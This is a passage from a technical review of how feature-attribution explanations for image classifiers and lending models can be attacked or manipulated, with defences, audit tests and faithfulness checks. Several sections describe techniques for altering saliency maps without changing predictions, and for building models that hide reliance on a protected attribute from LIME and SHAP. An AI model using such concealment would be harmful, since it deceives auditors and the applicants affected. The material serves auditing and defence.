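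- **λ** is the sharpest curvature of the surface near p. The gradient is always perpendicular to the surface, so it turns wherever the surface bends.
- **d(p, p₀)** is the length of the shortest path between the inputs that stays on the surface.
- **β** sets how sharply the network's units switch on. The bound assumes softplus units, which compute log(1 + e^(βz))/β and approach the ReLU, max(0, z), as β grows.
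- **C** is a constant that depends on the network's weights.

In the first example, the inputs with x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 0.00314 are 0.003 apart in a straight line, but the curve of equal output connecting them swings out and back, so it is 0.02 long. Its curvature reaches 10,000, so the bound is about 10,000 × 0.02 = 200. The bound rules out nothing here, because a change of direction can't exceed 2. It guarantees a change of at most 0.1 only for paths no longer than 0.00001.

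The surfaces of a ReLU network are made of flat pieces that meet at kinks. The curvature is infinite at the kinks, so the bound covers only smooth approximations of the network. The bound is useful in practice because it shows that reducing β, which rounds off the kinks, lowers the limit on how far the gradient can turn.

### Early experiments on image classifiers

Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly. They searched for changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 256 per pixel that would alter the attributions but not the predicted class. These changes greatly altered the attribution maps from plain gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, although Integrated Gradients was the hardest to attack. In one photograph, the change moved the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it.

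As a control, they changed each pixel by the same amount in a random direction. On average, less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three methods, though the overall shape of the maps hardly changed. Random noise therefore made the ranking of single pixels unreliable, but moving the highlighted region took a deliberate attack.

Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker can even choose the new attribution map. They adjusted an image over a few thousand steps to bring its map close to a target while keeping the network's outputs nearly constant. In one example, the manipulated map displayed a message that the explanation was manipulated. The attack worked for six methods, including Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, on 100 images each. The network, VGG-16, never changed its classification, and its outputs typically changed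 by about 0.001.

### Newer architectures

These attacks required access to the network's gradients. In *eXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) used only a model's predictions and explanations, and changed each image in a single step. They tested gradients, Integrated Gradients and a SHAP version of DeepLIFT on ImageNet photographs. For all three methods, the attack changed the maps more than Gaussian noise did, while the model's confidence mostly moved by less than 5%. ViT-B/16, a transformer, was more vulnerable than the older convolutional network ResNet-18. The comparison with noise slightly favours the attack, because the attacked images differed a little more from the originals than the noisy images did. At the strongest settings, which altered the maps most, the changes to the images could be visible to a person.

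Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked heatmaps from CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. The heatmaps show how closely each patch of an image matches a phrase. Overlap is the number of top patches shared before and after the attack, divided by the number of patches in either set. Across three model sizes, the reported overlap was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k. An overlap of 0.5 means two-thirds of the top patches stayed the same, so the attack changed these heatmaps but rarely replaced them entirely.

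The evidence that CLIP's predictions stayed the same is also weaker than it appears. No class probability changed by more than 0.004, but in the paper's comparison, ordinary attacks that changed the prediction moved probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. Babadi and Karimipour directly report whether their attack changed the prediction in two cases, and it did not in either.

### Deliberate changes and ordinary noise

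A hospital that compresses its scans or buys a new scanner also changes its images slightly, but not in the direction that alters the explanation most. When there are many inputs, a change in that direction has a much larger effect than a random change of the same size. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose a unit in the network gives them all weights of the same size, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. If every value shifts by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the unit's total shifts by 388ε. If each value shifts up or down at random, the total typically shifts by only about ε.

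A small input change can strongly affect a map without affecting the prediction much. Ghorbani and colleagues found that, for 1,000 small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the direction of input change that altered the map fastest was roughly perpendicular to the one that altered the prediction score fastest. An attacker can therefore change the map while leaving the score largely unchanged, which random noise would do only by accident.

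The changes worth testing depend on who supplies the input. Ordinary noise is the right test when the images come from a hospital's own scanner and nobody gains from a misleading attribution map. Worst-case changes also matter when claimants send an insurer their own photographs.

### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, which almost completely removes the ripple in the first example if the noise is large enough. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, the slope for x₂ shrinks by a factor of e^(−50), so the average over the full noise distribution is essentially (1, 0) at every value of x₂. With noise of standard deviation 0.001, the factor is only e^(−0.5), so a slope of 10 becomes 6.1.

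If no gradient is longer than L and the noise has standard deviation σ, moving the input by a distance r changes the exact average gradient by at most 0.8 × L × r/σ. In the example, L is about 10, so moving x₂ by 0.0016 changes the average by at most 1.3, whereas the plain gradient changes by 10.3.

A finite sample is less reliable. With 50 noisy copies, the estimated slope for x₂ typically differs from 0 by about 1, which is as large as the slope for x₁. Reducing that error to 0.1 takes 5,000 copies. The average also hides the model's high sensitivity to tiny changes in x₂ at x₂ = 0.

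A related defence is to combine several attribution methods. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey, describes an example in which an attack on one method had much less effect on the average map of three others. This defence is not guaranteed to work, because an attacker who knows about the average can target it.

### Smoother activations

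Dombrowski and colleagues proposed computing the explanation on a copy of the network that replaces ReLUs with softplus units, with β around 1. The original network still makes the predictions, so accuracy is unchanged. Computing the explanation takes a single backward pass. They proved that, for a network with one unit, this method is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular bell-shaped noise distribution. In their experiments on deeper networks, both methods largely restored the original explanation maps of manipulated images and were harder to attack directly than the unsmoothed versions.

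For a single ReLU, the gradient jumps from 0 to 1 as its input z crosses 0. If softplus with β = 1 replaces the ReLU, the gradient rises only from 0.4975 at z = −0.01 to 0.5025 at z = 0.01. However, this smoothing makes the explanation a less accurate description of the real network. At z = −1, the real unit is off and has a gradient of 0, but its softplus copy has a gradient of 0.27, so its inputs still receive attribution. The curvature bound provides the guarantee and tightens as β falls, but it gives a definite radius only if someone can calculate C.

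### Training for stable attributions

Another option is to make the model itself smoother. *Adversarial training* searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the error, then trains the network on the changed image. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that this made saliency maps sparser and more stable under Gaussian noise. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) explains the sparsity in two-layer ReLU networks, where adversarial training acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries and so pushes many entries to zero.

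Adversarial training also made the networks much less accurate, as the table shows. The table's last three columns measure how much the gradient map changes relative to the model's output, and lower is better. "Both" adds a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps.

| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Adversarial | Both | Instability: ordinary | Adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
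| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

By this measure, adversarial training made the maps less stable, and blurring only partly reversed this. Part of the increase in instability may arise because the measure divides by the change in the output, which adversarial training is designed to reduce.

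*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) defines the *fragility* of the gradient at an input as the most the gradient can change within a chosen radius. In the sine example at x₂ = 0, the fragility is about 10 for a radius of 0.0016 and 20 for a radius of 0.00314. The paper's method uses annotations that mark irrelevant features, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, and penalises the largest gradient for those features within the radius.

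Finding that largest gradient exactly is intractable, so training uses three approximations. Two of them, random sampling and gradient-based search, can miss the worst point. The third calculates an upper limit that holds throughout the radius, but only for the marked features and the inputs for which it is computed. This kind of training raised accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points over earlier methods that use such annotations, because the tests penalised reliance on irrelevant features. It requires people to annotate training examples, although marking 20% of them was enough.

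### Certified attributions

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a guarantee that works with any attribution method:

1. Choose a percentage K, and turn each map into a yes/no map of its top K% of pixels.
2. Compute this map for 100 copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.15.
3. Certify a pixel as important or unimportant if a statistical test shows that more than 75% of all noisy copies would agree. Otherwise, abstain.

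A certified pixel keeps its label under any change to the image smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 × 0.67 = 0.10, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The certificates hold with 99.9% confidence. They apply to the majority vote over noisy copies, so they do not cover the original scores, the order of pixels within the top K% or the model's prediction.

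The radius is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, rounding them to 256 levels typically moves a 224-by-224 colour image by about 0.44. Changing every value by 8 levels, the limit in the 2017 attacks, moves it by about 12. To certify a radius of 12 with the same 75% threshold, the noise would need a standard deviation of 18, which would destroy the image. These certificates therefore do not protect against the attacks described above, or even against every rounding error.

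Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. On ResNet-18, they could certify almost no pixels at the input level for plain gradients, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and averages the results, had the largest share of certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. Removing the pixels these two methods marked as important also reduced the classifier's confidence most sharply.

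An attribution method can have a high share of certified pixels and still fail to locate the relevant part of an image. At the networks' final layer, plain gradients had a very high share, but only because they produced nearly the same grid pattern every time. When the test image combined four photographs, the gradient maps located the right one no better than chance.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, certify a different kind of stability. They give the model only the features that an explanation selects, then add a few others at random and measure how often the prediction stays the same. In one example, a vision transformer classified an image as a sea turtle from the patches LIME had selected, but adding three more patches changed the prediction to coral reef. Estimating this rate to within ε with probability 1 − δ takes log(2/δ)/(2ε²)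 samples, or 185 for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence. The certificate needs no smoothing and doesn't reduce accuracy, but it doesn't cover noise in the input.

### When an explanation should change

An explanation can change and still be correct, as (1, 10) and (1, −0.3) both are where they apply in the sine example, but all these defences treat the change as a fault. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their own attacks, since a saliency map measures sensitivity at one input and, after an attack, correctly measures it at the new one. They attribute the fragility to the network. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) adds that a method would be perfectly stable if it gave every input the same explanation, however wrong.

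There is some experimental evidence that stability and faithfulness conflict. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable of the methods they tested but the least faithful, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less stable and more faithful. But they measured faithfulness by comparing attributions with the drop in output when pixels are set to a baseline. This tests how much pixels contribute to the output, whereas SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the output is to them, so SmoothGrad would probably have scored poorly even if stability and faithfulness didn't conflict.

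Kiourti and colleagues also object that a method can score badly on standard stability tests because of the model's behaviour. They propose comparing only inputs for which the model gives similar outputs. With this rule, the methods ranked in the same order on well-trained and badly trained networks, which was not true of older measures. But similar outputs don't guarantee similar local behaviour. In the sine example, the slope for x₂ reverses between x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 0.00314, although the outputs at those two points are identical.

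*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) argues more precisely that if an explanation varies much more than the model does, its worst error over nearby inputs must be large.

That argument is persuasive when people apply an explanation beyond the exact input, as they usually do. Increasing x₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, while no change in x₂ can move it by more than 0.02, yet someone who sees the gradient (1, 10) will expect x₂ to matter more. The gradient is faithful for steps much smaller than 0.001 but badly misleading for larger ones. An unstable attribution may therefore be correct, but only for changes too small to interest most users. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) treats the balance between faithfulness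 and robustness as a choice to make for each task.

### A stability check

1. Choose realistic changes. Recompress the image, scan the document again or round incomes to the nearest $100. If that is impractical, add Gaussian noise about as large as the measurement error.
2. Make 50 changed copies and run the model on each. Discard those whose predicted class changes or whose probability moves by more than a set amount, such as 0.01, and report how many were discarded. The number can be large. In one of Kiourti and colleagues' examples, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class in about half the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 did so in 85%.
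3. Explain the remaining copies with the same method, baseline and random seed. Record how many of the top five features stay in the top five and how often a sign reverses. For images, compare the totals for whole regions as well as single pixels.
4. Count only variation beyond the spread of reruns on the original input with different seeds.
5. Repeat with half and twice as much noise, and report the level at which the main features change.

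*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) uses a single score to measure how stable an explanation is when the input changes slightly. It rescales each list of attributions to sum to 1, measures the difference between the lists with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and subtracts the average divergence from 1. A score near 1 means the explanation barely changes.

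This rescaling requires non-negative numbers, so a user might first take absolute values. In the sine example, (1, 10) and (1, −10) would then get a perfect score despite the reversed sign. An explanation that is zero for every feature in every copy also gets a perfect score. The framework measures fidelity separately and then averages the two scores, but reporting both is better because a high stability score can hide poor fidelity in the average.

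Looking at an attribution map is no substitute for testing whether it stays stable under small input changes. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* found that its noise measure had a rank correlation of at least 0.91 with two measures of stability, but at most 0.66 with measures of how concentrated or compressible a map is.

If attributions to single features are unstable but those to groups or regions are stable, the tester can report the groups. If the groups are unstable too, the tester can use a smoothed attribution and state the noise level, or run the model on inputs with particular changes and measure the effect. Passing the check is evidence only of stability under ordinary noise. If the person supplying the input could gain from a misleading explanation, the tester also has to search for the most damaging changes, and failing to find any doesn't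 prove that none exist.

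## Models and reference data that make explanations misleading

A loan applicant who receives a list of attributions controls only her own input, while the lender controls the model, the attribution method and the background data. The lender can change the list through any of these three without changing any decision.

The models (1 − c)x₁ + cx₂ agree on all real data because x₁ and x₂ are equal in every row, but their gradient, (1 − c, c), depends on c. Suppose x₁ records something the lender must not use, and x₂ is an innocuous-looking column that carries the same information. The gradient gives x₁ all the credit when c = 0 and none when c = 1. When c = 2, the gradient is (−1, 2), as if the forbidden feature counted in the opposite direction.

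The attribution for c = 1 is faithful, since that model ignores x₁. But it misleads anyone who concludes that the lender treats people with different values of x₁ alike, because their scores differ by exactly as much as when c = 0.

### How much freedom the data leave

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that a model's gradient can be manipulated without changing its predictions on real data. Suppose a model has D input features, but real data lie on a smooth manifold with only d dimensions. At each real input, d directions run along the manifold and the other D − d lead off it. The model's predictions on real data determine its slope in the first d directions but not in the others. So for any model with bounded slopes and any target list of attributions, there is another model that makes the same predictions on all real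 data and has a gradient within a mean squared error of d/D of the target.

The bound follows from scaling the gradient and the target so that no entry exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. Each of the d fixed entries then misses its target by at most 1, and the other D − d match exactly, so the average squared error is at most d/D.

For images of 28 by 28 pixels, D is 784. If the data had d = 20 independent directions, the bound d/D would be about 0.026. A target map in which 5% of the pixels have the value 0.5 and the rest are zero has a mean square of 0.0125, so a blank map would also fall within the bound. The theorem guarantees a close match only when d/D is small compared with the target's mean square.

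In experiments, Anders and colleagues produced image classifiers whose attribution maps resembled a shape unrelated to the image, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single classifier produced misleading maps with gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

The theorem's proof covers gradients, gradient times input and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation, and the paper containing the proof also proposes a way to resist the manipulation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) overstates the theorem by describing it as showing that no axiomatic method for explaining a finished model can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones.

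Methods that run the model on altered inputs have a similar weakness, because many of those inputs are unlike real data. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed on three datasets that a model can be built to hide its reliance on a protected attribute from LIME and SHAP. Changing the background data can also shift SHAP values, even if the model stays the same. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example in which this moves almost all the credit from one feature to another.

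### Projecting the gradient onto the data

Training does not determine a model's slopes in directions that lead away from the data, so one defence is to discard those slopes. In the two-feature example, all real cases lie along the direction (1, 1). Projecting a gradient onto that direction replaces both entries with their average, so the attribution (1 − c, c) becomes (½, ½) whatever value of c the supplier chooses.

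Anders and colleagues call the general version a tangent-space projection. Any two models that agree on the data manifold have the same projected gradient. Using the projection requires estimating the manifold's directions at each input. For handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, they fitted a flat surface through the nearest training examples. The CIFAR-10 photographs were too sparse for that, so the team trained a second network to learn the manifold, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs. They expect larger photographs to be difficult and to take a lot of computation.

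Projection doesn't remove all of the manipulation if the direction is estimated inaccurately. With an estimate of (1, 0.8) instead of (1, 1), the projected gradient is (0.61, 0.49) for c = 0 and (0.49, 0.39) for c = 1. Anders and colleagues also tried to manipulate the projected maps directly and found them much more resistant than ordinary maps.

The projected gradient also depends on the features' units. If the lender records x₂ on a scale with numbers twice as large, so that x₂ = 2x₁, the real data lie along (1, 2) and the model f = x₁ has a projected gradient of (0.2, 0.4). When x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ by 2, x₁ accounts for 0.2 of the change in the output and x₂ for 0.8. Because the change of units moves credit from x₁ to x₂, an auditor should standardise the features before projecting.

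The projection also removes information that some users need. If one of the two records fails, the models with c = 0 and c = 1 will behave very differently, and only the plain gradient shows this in advance. The projection gives the same attribution, (½, ½), to a lender who has never used x₁ and a lender who uses only x₁.

### Realistic samples for LIME and SHAP

The equivalent defence for LIME and SHAP is to run the model only on realistic inputs. If the artificial inputs look like ordinary applicants, the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can't affect the explanation. Exact conditional Shapley values achieve this in theory, which is why they split credit equally between exact duplicates for every c.

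*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) reviews three methods that reduced the concealment Slack and colleagues had demonstrated. Neighbourhood SHAP takes its background data from cases close to the input. CLIME, a variant of LIME, generates only altered copies of the input that satisfy rules written by experts. EMaP alters inputs in ways that preserve the overall shape of the data. But CLIME needs discrete data as well as the experts' rules, and it is unclear whether neighbourhood SHAP keeps the properties that make Shapley values attractive.

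More realistic samples also make it harder to tell whether a model uses a feature or the feature is only correlated with others that it uses. Conditional values can attribute part of a prediction to race even when the model doesn't use race, as in the earlier court example. An auditor who switches to conditional values is therefore less likely to miss a concealed feature, but more likely to wrongly accuse a lender of using one.

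### Looking for anomalous answers

Carmichael and Scheirer propose a test that needs only the ability to run the model. The auditor collects real cases and records the model's decisions on them. For any further input, the test finds the 15 nearest real cases and compares their decisions with the new one. The score is

b / (a + b),

where a is the distance to the farthest of these neighbours with the same decision and b is the distance to the farthest with the opposite decision. If a = 1 and b = 3, the score is 0.75. If all the neighbours have the same decision as the new input, the score is 1, and if all have the opposite decision, it is 0.

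A model that behaves differently on artificial inputs tends to get lower scores on them than on real cases. The test statistic is roughly the drop in average score. Carmichael and Scheirer computed it for models that concealed their use of a sensitive feature and for models that did not. Where a cell has two values, each is for a different concealing model.

| Dataset | LIME, no concealment | LIME, concealment | SHAP, no concealment | SHAP, concealment |
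|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

The test detected every concealing model without a false alarm, but for LIME this required a threshold between 0.11 and 0.12. The scores at both ends of that range varied by about 0.01 between runs, and an auditor who didn't already know the answers would have had no reason to choose that threshold. For SHAP, any threshold from 0 to 0.12 worked. All the models were simple rules based on one or two features. A complicated model that conceals nothing might well behave oddly on artificial inputs and raise a false alarm.

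An auditor can use the same scores to repair an explanation by discarding artificial inputs with low scores, generating replacements and running LIME or SHAP on the resulting set. On the COMPAS data, this brought race back among the top features. It worked less well in one of the LIME tests on crime data, where the sensitive feature ranked second more often but not first.

The test needs fairly little data. Using only 10% of the COMPAS training cases hardly reduced its accuracy, and its results stabilised above about 1,000 artificial inputs. However, the auditor has to obtain realistic cases independently, and a supplier who charges for queries can make the test expensive. Carmichael and Scheirer did not study models that conceal their behaviour only occasionally, which other researchers have found hard to detect.

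Such a test also cannot determine the value of c. Swapping the two columns turns the model x₁ into the model x₂ and leaves the real data unchanged. If the artificial inputs are also symmetric in the two columns, the test must flag both models or neither.

### Background data chosen by the auditor

The applicant in the loan example earns $20,000. Her income gets an attribution of −1.0 against a background with an average income of $40,000, but 0 against one with an average of $20,000. Both attributions are calculated correctly, so checking the calculation won't reveal that someone chose the background for its result.

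The obvious remedy is for the auditor to choose the background, or for both sides to agree on it before anyone sees the attributions. Recomputing the attributions with two or three other reasonable backgrounds then shows how much they depend on that choice. Without these checks, it is hard to justify trusting a sample that the company discloses. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies a company that may disclose only part of its data to an auditor and picks the part that makes a fairness measure look good. It concerns decisions rather than attributions, but a company could select background rows for the same reason.

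An outside auditor may not have a representative set of applicants, though, and Bordt and colleagues point out that lending has no clear criteria for a suitable dataset. A well-chosen background also doesn't change the model. If the background rows are real, x₁ and x₂ have the same average, so their Shapley values for an applicant stay in the ratio (1 − c) to c whichever rows the auditor picks.

### Access to the weights and training records

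*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines whether applicants could check a lender's explanations by pooling what the lender sends them. It covers methods such as LIME and gradients, which imply that a simple rule imitates the model in some region around each case. Checking that rule requires other real cases in the same region. If a region holds one applicant in 1,000, then 10,000 pooled cases provide about ten for each check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to a region's share of the population.

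That share can be tiny. In an artificial example with data on three nested spheres, any linear rule that is wrong less than a sixth of the time covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, this is less than one person in a billion. Real tabular datasets with few features can be much easier to check. The analysis leaves out Shapley values because it isn't clear which region or rule they imply, but it supports the conclusion that an auditor of a complex model needs more than the model's decisions and their explanations.

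An auditor who has the weights can compute gradients, project them and rerun any attribution method with her own settings. If she also has the training data and code, she can retrain the model and check whether the attributions are typical of the training procedure. If most retrained models have c near 0.5 and the deployed one has c = 1, she has reason to ask the lender why. She also has reason to ask why training code refers to explanations, although some legitimate training methods also penalise gradients.

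None of this helps if the lender shows the auditor one model and uses another. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, address this with cryptography, without revealing the weights:

1. The lender publishes a commitment, a short string that binds it to one set of weights.
2. For each case, the lender and the customer both contribute a random number, and together these determine LIME's samples. The lender therefore can't rerun LIME until it likes the result.
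3. The lender sends the prediction, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that both came from the committed weights and the agreed version of LIME.

In the version that Yadav and colleagues recommend, the proof took about 1.2 minutes to create and 0.11 seconds to check. The neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, and LIME used 300 samples, so a large model could take far longer. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't rule out a model that someone trained to give innocuous explanations. A lender with c = 1 would pass every check. Ruling out such a model would also require a proof of how it was trained.

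### What an interested party's explanation is worth

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, in which the provider of an explanation gains if nobody can contest the decision. They argue that explanations of individual predictions serve no purpose in adversarial settings. A rejected applicant needs a correct explanation to contest the decision, but a complicated model has no uniquely correct explanation. The provider can choose the method, its settings, the model and the reference data, which lets it pick a convenient explanation from many defensible ones without falsifying anything.

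Their experiments show that an explanation may reveal little. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values for the same patient could be quite different. On breast cancer data, the SHAP values of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of one trained on random labels.

A given model has one correct list of attributions once someone has fixed the method, settings, background data and scale, so the claim that there is no correct explanation needs qualifying. A regulator could specify these, even if other specifications would be equally reasonable, to stop the provider from choosing them after seeing the results. That would remove three of the provider's four choices, leaving only the choice of model.

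Bordt and colleagues also argue that an auditor who can query the model doesn't need explanations, because she can test its decisions directly. *XAudit* (2022) partly counters this, finding that counterfactual explanations greatly help an auditor determine which features a linear classifier is sensitive to. The smallest change that reverses the decision on an applicant is proportional to the classifier's weights, so a single counterfactual reveals their relative sizes, while a yes-or-no decision reveals very little. A false counterfactual removes this advantage, so counterfactuals are most useful when the auditor can verify them.

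Direct tests of decisions are open to manipulation too. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate that to hide a gap in approval rates between two groups, a provider must change at least as many answers as the gap times the number of cases in the smaller group. With 400 cases split evenly, two changed answers can hide a gap of one percentage point. If the auditor knows the true answers to 20 cases, her chance of noticing the manipulation is at most about 10%.

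Their defence requires the provider to answer a much larger set of cases and uses cryptography to hide which ones count. The provider then has to change many more answers to be confident of passing. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements and deleted the advertisements those searches would find. The defence protects tests of decisions, and an auditor could use it alongside her own attributions.

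When a lender's own explanation gives a large role to a protected characteristic, the auditor should take it seriously, because the lender had every reason to avoid that result. She still has to rule out correlation and the suppressor effect, in which a model uses a characteristic to remove its influence. An explanation that shows no such role is much weaker evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model relies on race, and that the lender could produce a clean explanation 90% of the time if it did and 95% of the time if it didn't. Receiving a clean explanation lowers her estimate only to 19%. If using her own background data, tests and access to the weights reduces the chance of a clean result for a model that relies on race from 90% to 20%, a clean result lowers her estimate to 5%.

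## Testing whether an attribution is faithful to the model

An auditor who has the model's weights and her own background data still needs to test whether her attribution method describes the model correctly, because an attribution can look sensible without being faithful.

### Why a plausible attribution can be wrong

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. An edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembled the maps from several attribution methods. Because it outlines the main object in a photograph, a person who expects the classifier to rely on that object will probably accept the outline as an explanation, even though it would be the same for a classifier that had learned nothing.

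A faithful attribution can look wrong. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that models may rely on shortcuts that differ from human intuition. If a network recognises a bird species by the reeds behind it, a faithful map highlights the reeds. A test that compares maps with hand-drawn outlines of birds would fail that map but give a respectable score to an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all.

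### Randomisation checks

A quick test of faithfulness is to destroy what the model has learned and see whether the attribution changes. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and computed a new attribution map at each stage. They also shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. For example, if a method gives the same map for a network trained on scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

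Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero as the gradient passes back through each ReLU, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by Grad-CAM's map.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the signs were kept. Suppose a model adds up weighted pixels, the image is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the baseline is black. With trained weights of (2, −1, 3, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (2, −1, 0, 0). With random weights of (−1, 2, 1, −3), it gives (−1, 2, 0, 0). Both maps highlight the two bright pixels, and their rank correlation is 0.78 for absolute values but −1 for signed values. In the experiments, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the absolute values stayed similar and the outline of a bird remained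 visible. Someone who plots only absolute values could mistake a random network's map for a real explanation.

Passing this check shows only that the attribution depends on the weights. Grad-CAM passes even though it can highlight parts of an image that the network cannot use. *GeoXplain* (2026), which ran the check on a weather-forecasting model, treats passing as necessary but not as proof of validity.

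A failed test is also ambiguous. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can bias the test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of the digit, which is the correct result for the trained network. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. One task combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. The evidence is example images rather than scores, but it shows that these maps can depend on what a network has learned.

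Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test scores similarity between maps. A common measure, SSIM, depends on the covariance between matching patches. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so the test counts them as very different and the method passes. A method can therefore score better by producing noisier maps, which can favor noisy methods such as plain gradients.

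Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, nothing above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful method must give that pixel zero attribution before and after the randomisation. They found that Guided Backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than gradient methods on the randomisation check, but clearly better on a test that blurred image regions and measured the effect on the prediction. The randomisation check is therefore useful for raising doubts about a method, but not for ranking methods.

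The result can also depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, but the overlap between the top tenth of patches fell to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity tends to be high for smooth maps without negative values. For example, (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.989, although they rank the features in opposite orders.

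Some failures are clear whichever measure is used. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier, and the attribution maps from one of its own methods, SplitLRP, still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original maps. Those layers turn the network's internal features into a choice of class, so a map that ignores them explains little about why the network chose one class over another.

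### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test replaces features with baseline values, from highest to lowest attribution, and plots the model's output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output falls early, so a lower curve is better. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, so a higher curve is better.

Suppose the model is f = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is all zeros. Deleting features in the correct order of importance, x₁, x₂, x₃, gives outputs of 7, 3, 1 and 0, which average 2.75. The reverse order gives 7, 6, 4 and 0, which average 4.25. Inserting features in the correct order gives 0, 4, 6 and 7, which average 4.25, while the reverse order averages 2.75. A lower average is better for deletion and a higher one is better for insertion, so the correct ranking scores better on both tests.

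Now suppose that every feature is 0 or 1 and that x₂ and x₃ are equal in all real data. A second model subtracts 6 whenever x₂ and x₃ differ, which never happens in a real case. The two models agree on every real row, but their deletion curves don't:

| Order of deletion | First model | Average | Second model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 7, 3, 1, 0 | 2.75 | 7, 3, −5, 0 | 1.25 |
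| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 7, 5, 1, 0 | 3.25 | 7, −1, −5, 0 | 0.25 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 7, 6, 4, 0 | 4.25 | 7, 0, 4, 0 | 2.75 |

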